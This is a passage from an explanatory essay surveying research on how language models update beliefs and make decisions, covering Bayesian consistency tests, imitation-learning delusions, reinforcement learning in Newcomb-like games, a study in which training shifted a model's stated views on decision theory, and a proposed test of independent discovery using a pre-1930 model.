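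Those models are now old, and few people use a language model to generate coin tosses. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to multiple-choice questions. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, each answered the same question repeatedly with their earlier answers in context. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of earlier answers with five that the model had given independently removed most of the drift.

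The answers did not improve once the probabilities settled. On a test of common sense, Llama was right 50% of the time using its settled probabilities when it started without those five answers, compared with 78% when it answered once as usual. The martingale property is also a weak requirement. Ben meets it by never changing his probability, and over two tosses even Cleo meets it, because her 0.32 and 0.68 also average 0.5.

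Drift can also occur while a model reasons. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to rate how strongly each step of the reasoning supported a conclusion. The score measures how well the starting belief predicts the change in belief, and a Bayesian should score zero on average. Step-by-step reasoning scored above zero in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions, so beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The average for contested value questions was 0.103. At that rate, a belief that starts at 0.7 gains about 0.02 more per step than one that starts at 0.5.

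Random errors in rating the starting belief can't explain positive scores, because a belief rated too high will tend to look lower at the next step, which pushes the score down. A more serious objection is that the martingale property concerns what reasoners expect by their own credences, whereas this test averages over real questions. A Bayesian whose first answers were too close to the middle would also tend to move away from it as evidence came in. But on questions about future events, higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, which suggests that the added confidence was mostly unjustified. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, but He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

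### The order of the evidence

After a head and a tail, Ada's forecast is 0.5 whichever came first. With language models, the order of the evidence often affects the result. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten and filled the other places with the same neutral items in the same order. In four of the models, including Qwen3 both with and without written reasoning, the evidence moved the stated belief further when it came first.

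*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models balanced evidence for and against a claim. The models were more likely to keep their initial belief when the supporting documents came first. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave the same observations in several orders to a language model and to a standard Bayesian method for estimating an unknown curve. The Bayesian method always reached the same final state, but the language model's final state depended on the order.

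These results count against a model only if the order of the evidence carries no information. People often put their best evidence first, so a model trained on human writing might have learned to treat earlier evidence as more important. Someone who knew that the order was arbitrary should ignore it, but prompts rarely include that information.

### Whether the stated probabilities fit together

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of Ada's two coins being the one tossed, and a probability of heads of 0.8 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second. If the toss lands heads and the model then assigns 0.65 to the first coin, its answers are inconsistent, because its earlier probabilities imply 0.8. We can check this without knowing the correct prior.

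*BASIL* (2025) compares stated posteriors with calculated ones in this way. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) instead uses the probabilities a model assigns to words to calculate the updates it should make, and correlates these with the updates it does make. Correlation is a lenient measure here, since a model that always updated half as much as it should would still get a perfect score.

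In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem of this kind. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates who is the doctor, is told that one of them recently performed surgery, and estimates again. It also estimates how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. In at least 99% of trials, the models' estimate for nurses was exactly zero, which implies that the person who operated must be the doctor. When Claude estimated the surgery figures first, it gave this a probability of 100% in all 210 trials. When it estimated them last, its median answer was 95%, which contradicted the zero it then gave for nurses. The models came close to the Bayesian answer with either order, but how close depended on the order.

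*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much weight a model gives its own prior when someone proposes an answer. Conditionalization gives the prior a weight of 1. On arithmetic questions, nine models gave it weights between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.5, a model that assigned one answer four times the probability of another would assign it only twice the probability after someone proposed a third answer. Ben makes the same kind of mistake when he changes the ratio between possibilities that his evidence doesn't distinguish. The models gave their prior more weight when a user proposed a value than when a software tool supplied the same value.

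Filbry and colleagues asked a model related questions about real future events and checked its answers for inconsistencies that would allow a Dutch book. For instance, a film can't be more likely to get a rating of at least 95% than a rating of at least 90%. They asked the questions both within one conversation and in separate ones. Separate conversations are the harder test, because the model can't see its other answers and adjust to them.

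### From probabilities to choices

A model that reports good probabilities may still choose badly. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the loss from a bad choice into two parts. *Belief loss* is what the model would lose by acting on its reported probability instead of the correct one. The *optimization residual* is the further loss from not choosing the best option given the reported probability.

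After a first head, the 60-pence ticket is worth 8 pence more than it costs:

| Reported chance of a second head | Choice | Belief loss (pence) | Residual (pence) | Total loss (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | Buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | Refuse | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.68 | Refuse | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.55 | Buy | 8 | −8 | 0 |

In the last row, the model chooses better than its report would recommend.

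Sun and colleagues gave models tables of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. In separate conversations, the models estimated the probability of the outcome in a new case and made decisions about it at nine cost ratios. With no more than one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors when they reasoned before answering. With five features, all three incurred some loss, and for Gemini and Claude most of it was belief loss. Part of this belief loss may reflect a different but reasonable interpretation of the data. The benchmark's correct answer depended only on how many features were present, and belief loss fell when Sun and colleagues recalculated it on the assumption that each feature mattered separately.

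Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 had large residuals even on the simplest tables. Sun and colleagues then gave it the probability and asked only for the decision. It chose correctly 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning, and reliably with reasoning. So a model that answers directly may have the correct probability and still fail to apply it to the costs.

### Teaching a model to imitate a Bayesian

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026) describes an experiment in which a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then sees which one the user wanted. After five rounds, it should have learned how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. A program that applies Bayes' rule to the 624 possible sets of preferences improved from 58% correct after one round to 81% after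 five. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 45% to 51%, and several smaller models did barely better than the 33% they would get by guessing.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models in two ways. Some copies learned from the flights that users really chose, and others learned from the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations in the final round for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in that order:

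| Task | Before training | Trained on users' choices | Trained on the program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37, 38, 37 | 61, 62, 53 | 76, 75, 68 |
| Hotels | 37, 41, 36 | 53, 56, 48 | 66, 65, 59 |
| Web shopping | 54, 59, 43 | 61, 63, 66 | 73, 70, 69 |

The models trained only on flights, so the other two rows show how far the skill carried over. Hotels have the same kind of structure as flights, but the shopping task used descriptions of real products, for which there was no Bayesian program to imitate. The trained models also improved from round to round when 500 people replaced the simulated users. With these people, the models did better than the Bayesian program, which was built for users whose choices always match their preferences.

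Language models learn better from the program's guesses than from the right answers, which are users' actual choices, probably because the guesses are easier to learn from a limited number of examples. Early in a conversation, a user's choice depends largely on preferences that nobody could yet have inferred, whereas the program's guess depends only on the evidence so far. With unlimited data, training on users' choices should also lead to the Bayesian forecast.

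A model might score low here because it lacks the right posterior, has it but doesn't report it, or has it but doesn't act on it. Reports and choices alone can't always distinguish these causes. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) therefore trained simple decoders to read beliefs about the user from the internal activity of Qiu and colleagues' models. They then calculated which flight would be best given those beliefs.

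The beliefs decoded from the Gemma model trained on the program's guesses led to the Bayesian recommendation 86% of the time, and the model itself gave that recommendation 84% of the time. The model used nearly all the information the decoders could find, so its remaining errors came mainly from inaccurate beliefs. For the model trained on users' choices, the figures were 78% and 69%, so its beliefs were less accurate and it also made less use of them.

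Decoding a belief from a network doesn't show that the network uses it, as the untrained networks with readable counts demonstrated. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore overwrote part of the internal activity with a pattern typical of users with a particular strong preference, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The model trained on guesses scored 0.77 on this test, while the one trained on users' choices scored 0.52, close to chance. In the top layers of the first model, the decoders could still read the belief, but changing it there had no effect on the recommendation.

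Stating a belief and using it are separate abilities, as in Wu's example of two systems with the same posterior, and models are sometimes better at stating beliefs. Qiu and colleagues asked their models to rate each of the user's preferences from 1 to 5, and recommendations calculated from those ratings were generally better than the ones the models gave directly.

### Reward in place of evidence

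Developers often train models on reward while penalising them for moving away from the original model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the old one. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the best possible result. If answer y earns reward r(y), then

new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

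where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This has the form of Bayes' theorem, with the original model as the prior and e^(r/β) in the place occupied by the probability of the evidence. Practical training methods only approximate this result.

The shared form doesn't make the new probabilities better supported. Suppose a model that has seen no tosses names each of Ada's coins half the time. Human raters happen to prefer the answer that it is the 0.8 coin, so they give that answer a reward β × log 4 higher than the other. Training multiplies the odds of that answer by four, and the model now names the 0.8 coin with probability 0.8. Ada reaches the same probability after seeing a head, but the model reaches it without any toss. The formula matches conditionalization only if the reward for each answer is β times the logarithm of the probability that answer gives to some real observation, plus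 a constant that is the same for every answer.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model must predict the second toss after a first head, and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. "Heads" earns 0.68 on average and "tails" 0.32. If the original model said "heads" with probability 0.68 and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of "heads" by about 37, so the model says "heads" 99% of the time. This policy is good for earning reward, but 0.99 is no longer a credence in a second head.

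A reward can target a model's credences if it scores the model's stated probabilities with a strictly proper scoring rule. Sun and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B on tables of data, weather reports and clinical notes. Rewarding accurate probabilities made the stated probabilities more accurate, but the model's decisions improved much less when it made them in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but left the stated probabilities almost as inaccurate as before. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a shortcut from the evidence to the choice. Rewarding accurate probabilities on some examples and good decisions on others improved both.

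### Comparison with people

People also fall short of Bayes' rule, more on some tasks than others. In a study by Qiu and colleagues, people recommending flights to some of the simulated users improved from 39% correct after one round to 47% after five. They improved more than most of the untrained models did, but finished far below the Bayesian program's 81%. On the hospital problem, the answers of 294 people in an earlier study by Cao and colleagues differed only slightly from what their own estimates implied. That problem involves familiar facts and a single piece of evidence, whereas the flight task requires people to keep track of several preferences at once.

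The order of the questions also affected people, but less than it affected the models. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible effect), Vitali and Banaji put the effect at 0.33 for people, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Claude.

Cao and colleagues had also found that people who judged a surgeon more likely to be a man rated someone else who said so as unintelligent and immoral. Vitali and Banaji found the same pattern in both language models, where it was stronger than in people. A learner can apply Bayes' rule and still disapprove of someone else who gives the same answer.

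## Whether a learner could find the decision theory behind the rule

The derivations concern acts as well as credences, so a system that forecasts like a Bayesian has learned only part of what they cover. It also needs a way to treat its own choices, which can be evidence about the world, causes of what happens next, or outputs of a policy that someone else can read. Different kinds of training can lead a system to treat its choices in opposite ways.

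### Mistaking a guess for evidence

Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. In each of thousands of games, an expert knows which box has the prize and opens it. A network trains on records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Training on log loss leads the network to the right forecasts, which are a probability of 1/2 for each box at first and certainty of a prize once the expert has opened one.

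Now the designer lets the network play by opening whichever box it predicts the expert would open. It picks one at random. It still predicts a prize with probability 1, although it will find a frog half the time. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this a delusion. The network treats its own guess as evidence about the prize because every choice in its training came from someone who knew where the prize was.

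Let θ be the location of the prize, a the choice of box, and o what the box turns out to hold. In the expert's games, the posterior for θ is proportional to

P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The middle factor accounts for what the expert's choice reveals about the expert's knowledge. The network's own guess provides no such information, so the factor should be dropped when the network chooses. This treats the network's act as an intervention from outside the causes it has learned about. Each location then keeps its prior probability of 1/2 until the network opens a box, and the predicted probability of finding a prize is also 1/2.

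The mistake can outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulate an imitator playing five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing, it should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, against any other machine, by three. But if it also counts its own choice as an expert's, it multiplies those odds by six, so they double despite the loss. In two of three sample runs, the imitator that made this mistake stuck to a wrong machine. When it treated its choices as interventions, it had settled on the best machine by the end of all three.

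The network has learned "I guessed box 1" but responds as if it had learned "an expert opened box 1", so conditionalization isn't at fault. As with Bonnie's cups, the right response depends on how the evidence came about.

To correct this in training, Ortega and colleagues let the network make its own pick and then have the expert reveal the right one. The network's loss depends on the probability it had given to the expert's pick, while its own pick goes into its history. This requires an expert to be available during training. Recordings of an expert aren't enough, however many there are, because they can't show what would have followed once the network departs from what the expert did. The designer also has to know what causes what, because if opening a box put the prize inside it, the network's confidence would be justified.

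The same problem arises outside games. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that learned from drivers who could tell when the road was icy. The car infers from its own high speed that there is no ice. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) extends the analysis to hidden facts that change during a task and that the expert knows only in part.

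*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that training a network on the results of its own actions can also reduce its delusions. The network first learned to open a padlock with 15 switches by training on games played by experts who knew the code. Ten switches had the same setting in every game, but the last five varied, so the network had to guess them. Retraining it on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures, cut a measure of its delusion from 1.386 to 0.177. It found the code only slightly more often than before (17.1% instead of 16.3%), but it predicted its chances of success much more accurately.

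Douglas and colleagues also describe a failure that involves no hidden facts. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. A network trains on players who choose at random, and the designer then asks it to play as the winners did. Two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, because a random player who starts with a diamond completes the set only one time in four. The network usually starts with a heart too, even though it would complete the set if it started with a diamond, because its first choice is based on how the random players continued. Retraining it repeatedly on its own winning games solves the problem, since the odds of starting with a diamond double each time, from 1:2 to 1:1 and then 2:1.

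### When an act really is evidence

Causal decision theory treats every act as an intervention, which can discard real evidence. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study idealised Bayesian agents that predict their own acts with the same model they use for everything else. When such an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, it takes its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice and cooperates. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a similar design and remarks that people have usually assumed, without proof, that it fails.

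The copy runs the same program as the agent, so their choices are correlated, whereas a random guess is unrelated to where the prize is. An evidential theorist who knew how the network made its guess would also give the prize a probability of 1/2. The delusion is therefore a mistake about probabilities and doesn't count in favour of causal theory. Meulemans and colleagues can set such mistakes aside because they assume that the agent's prior includes a true description of the world with the agent in it, but a network trained only on experts has no such description available to it.

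### Training against a predictor

Counterfactual mugging can be turned into a training environment, and no superhuman predictor is needed, because the designer can inspect the network. The following calculation is our own, not a published result. In each episode the designer tosses a coin. On heads, the network receives a request for $100 and pays with probability p. On tails, the designer works out p by examining the network, and gives it $10,000 with that probability. The expected return is

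½ × (−100p) + ½ × 10,000p = 4,950p.

One way to train the network is to search over whole policies. The designer makes many copies with slightly different weights, runs each for many episodes, and keeps the copies with the highest average return. Copies that are more likely to pay earn more, so the search arrives at p = 1.

*Policy gradient* methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, instead adjust the probability of each act the network took according to the return that followed. Here the network acts only on heads, where paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. The $10,000 comes on tails, when there is no act to reinforce. The method therefore estimates that raising p changes the return at a rate of ½ × (−100) = −50, and it drives p to zero.

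Suppose that, on tails, the designer draws an answer from the network instead of examining the network, pays $10,000 if the answer is "pay", and counts that answer as one of the network's acts. The $10,000 then reinforces paying.

| Training method | Estimated effect of raising p | Final p | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over whole policies | +4,950 | 1 | $4,950 |
| Policy gradient, real acts only | −50 | 0 | $0 |
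| Policy gradient, simulated acts included | +4,950 | 1 | $4,950 |

For any p, the expected payments are the same in all three rows. The last two rows differ only in which outputs the designer's software records as acts.

The methods disagree because separability fails in this game, and a method that credits only real acts improves the heads bracket alone.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a result about *value-based* learners, which estimate the average return of each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. If such a learner keeps trying every act and settles on a policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that each act it takes is the best one available given how the environment responds to that policy. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor reads the learner's probability p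 of taking one box. Taking one box then earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. Taking both is better by 5 whatever p is, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both every time, which earns 5, even though always taking one box would earn 10.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In another of their examples, Death predicts which of two cities you will choose and waits for you there. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, but a learner that nearly always picks its current favourite can't do that.

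Bell and colleagues leave policy gradients for later work. When we apply our calculation to their Newcomb problem, the estimated effect of raising p is 10p − (10p + 5) = −5, but the true effect is +5. A policy-gradient learner therefore also learns to take both boxes. Learners that assign values to whole policies do better, according to earlier work they cite.

What a learner arrives at also depends on how the prediction works. If the predictor foresees the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise unpredictably, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem in which taking one box has the higher average return. In an early experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) found that unmodified algorithms learned the solution with the highest expected utility.

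Bell and colleagues think such situations are common once other people know how a system behaves. Suppose a self-driving car chooses each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so a trial of this kind may favour careful driving. Once drivers know that a whole fleet is careful, they start cutting in front of its cars, and the trial no longer predicts how well the careful policy works.

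Rewards can introduce another decision theory. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent whose overseer scores each act by its expected value. The agent's behaviour then depends on both the decision theory it uses to seek a high score and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score.

### A change of theory without an argument

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether training in environments like these would also make a language model favour causal decision theory in abstract discussion. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports a 2026 test on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. The prompts described 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the model. Each player scored 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the cooperator lost 1.

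If the model cooperates with probability p, its average score against itself is p, so it does best by always cooperating. But the trainers sampled 16 answers to each prompt, graded each by its average score against the other 15, and reinforced answers that beat the group average. In groups containing both choices, answers that defected always got grades about 1.13 points higher than those that cooperated. Training therefore pushed the model to defect, even though this lowered its average score against itself.

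The model's stated opinions changed as well. It became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. On a set of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers switched from the evidential to the causal side and 2 switched the other way. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating with a copy is irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. The experimenters chose a simple environment in which the effect would be easy to produce, and they say they have no good estimate of how large it would be in commercial training.

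The model's opinion of causal theory changed because of how the trainers assigned credit, without anyone giving it a new argument for the theory. Human raters could likewise change a model's opinion of Ada's coin without tossing it. A model's statements about decision theory are therefore weak evidence that it has found a justification.

### Whether a Bayesian can question its own design

Wei Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) raises a deeper doubt, based on the history of decision theory. People began with no concept of probability and arrived in stages at expected value, Bayesian updating and the *universal prior*, which covers every world that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to shorter programs. Some then concluded that updating and the universal prior were mistaken or incomplete. Dai finds this puzzling, since such thoughts can't have helped our ancestors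 to survive. An agent built to maximise expected utility, with the prior and the updating rule fixed in its design, might be highly intelligent and still be unable to reach that conclusion.

The main example in the discussion of the prior was an imaginary black box that correctly reports whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this, so the universal prior gives such a box a probability of zero, which conditionalization can never raise. But a person who saw the box answer thousands of hard questions correctly would come to believe that it was such a box.

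Some readers replied that the agent loses little. One of the programs in its prior makes the same forecasts as that person and gains weight whenever those forecasts are right. The prior also gives some weight to a box that is correct whenever a proof below some enormous length exists, and in practice the agent could never tell that box from the real one. Dai answered that equally good forecasts don't guarantee equally good bets, because a person can bet on a number that has a short definition but no short program to compute it. These readers showed that the agent could usually do well enough, but they conceded Dai's main point, that it could never believe the real box exists.

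Dai's claim about updating is less secure. People disagree about whether Ada should pay after seeing heads, so an agent that refuses may not be missing anything. The agent can also work out for itself part of the case against updating, since it would commit to paying if it could do so before the predictor examined it.

Dai suggests three possible explanations for why people can question such rules: nearly all minds have philosophical ability and the fixed maximiser is an odd exception, evolution produced the ability as a side effect of selecting for something else, or people were lucky. One reader responded by rewriting the essay to be about astronomy. Our ancestors had no need to study galaxies, but eyes that can spot predators in the dark can also see stars. This makes a side effect seem quite likely, and other readers suggested possible origins, such as selection for winning arguments.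 Another proposal was that people look for simple approximations to complicated things, including their own decisions. Creatures that decide differently might then share our philosophical skills but reach different conclusions. Luck also remains possible, because only creatures that can reflect would ask why they can question such rules.

The most important reply for machine learning is that trained systems needn't be built like Dai's agent. A small network trained on Ada's two coins is like that agent because it can only output a forecast and has no way to suggest a third coin. But a language model can write that the coin may be fair, or that its prior was wrong, whatever prior its forecasts imply. It may also have learned many habits of reasoning, some of which conflict, so that it can use one to find faults in another, as one of Dai's readers suggested people do. This difference removes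 the barrier in Dai's argument, but it doesn't show that a model will make good criticisms or act on them.

Dai returned to this problem in 2019 in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, which divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in light of past debate. Dai thought machine learning might work for evaluation but would have difficulty with the other two, because there are few examples of new ideas to learn from and nobody can observe the changes inside a philosopher's head. Models that write out their reasoning and train on its results can now generate their own examples, but this helps most where the results can be checked, and in philosophy they seldom can be.

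### What language models have read

Oesterheld and colleagues' questions form a benchmark called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, it has 407 questions with correct answers as well as the 130 about attitudes. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes a question in which Alice is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes and must decide whether to buy a sleep mask. She may do better if she can't see the money, like the evidential theorist who would pay not to look inside the box. Random guessing scores 40% on the benchmark. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly.

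Models also agree on contested questions. In the Kimi study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless choice, as the correct theory in all 100 trials. The informal test *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* found that the major models all take one box and give Sleeping Beauty a credence of 1/3 in heads. It suggests that these answers may simply be common in the models' training text.

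Such results can't show that a model discovered anything independently. Before the extra training, when Kimi decided to cooperate with its copy, its written reasoning mentioned Newcomb's problem and Douglas Hofstadter, who had argued for cooperating in such cases. A model that produces Lewis's bookmaker or the split sum may likewise be recalling one of many published versions. Telling it to ignore what it has read doesn't solve this. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that asking a modern model to behave as if its training had ended earlier doesn't reliably remove what it learned from later text.

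### A test of independent discovery

A fair test needs a model that was not trained on the arguments. *Time Machine Experiments* describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1930. Its makers avoided modern AI tools for reading scanned pages, because these can insert present-day facts into old text. The training data could include Bayes' theorem and discussions of fair bets, but Ramsey's essay on probability appeared in 1931, and the work of Savage, Lewis, and Greaves and Wallace came later.

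The experimenters would first check whether text from after the cutoff had leaked into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, since a correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. A similar check could cover later ideas in decision theory. Any further training would have to use games and machine-checked mathematics, because a modern model that supplied examples or grades could pass on material from its own training data.

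The main question should not hint at the answer. Experimenters could describe Ada, Ben and Cleo and ask whether any of them has made a mistake, and why. A good answer would recognise that all three obey the laws of probability before and after the toss, propose a further requirement, and derive the updating rule from it. The experimenters should fix their follow-up questions in advance to avoid leading the model to the answer. Graders should not know which model wrote which answer. Comparing a version of the model trained on games with one that wasn't would show whether experience of acting under uncertainty helps.

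Today's strongest AI systems prove research-level theorems, so they could probably prove this one easily. The proof takes a few lines and works by splitting a sum over evidence. The hard part was noticing that the rule needed a defence and finding premises that could support one. Lewis's argument came more than two centuries after Bayes' essay, and Ramsey, who stated the rule in between, thought it obvious.

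Cooper and colleagues try to measure something closer to this. They ask models to rate 1,461 arguments against 560 short statements of a position, and compare the ratings with those of experts. In August 2026 the best models scored well below the estimated ceiling, but they were improving so quickly that Cooper and colleagues loosely expected them to start reaching it in about a year. One researcher rated nearly all the arguments and other people rated only some of them, so a model could score lower for spotting a flaw that the researcher had missed.

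In the test of discovery, experimenters should therefore ask the model to criticise its own premises. If it derived the rule from keeping to the best plan, it might answer that someone could deny being bound by earlier plans. Experimenters could then describe the coin-toss game with the predictor, without naming it, and ask what each training method would produce. A model that understood why the derivation works should predict that the methods will disagree, and identify the payment on tails as the reason. A model that had only learned to update, or to pay, would have no basis for that prediction. Failure would be hard to interpret, because a 13-billion-parameter model trained on old books may be too weak for the task, but success in a model with no leaks in its training data would show that a learner can find the theory without reading it.
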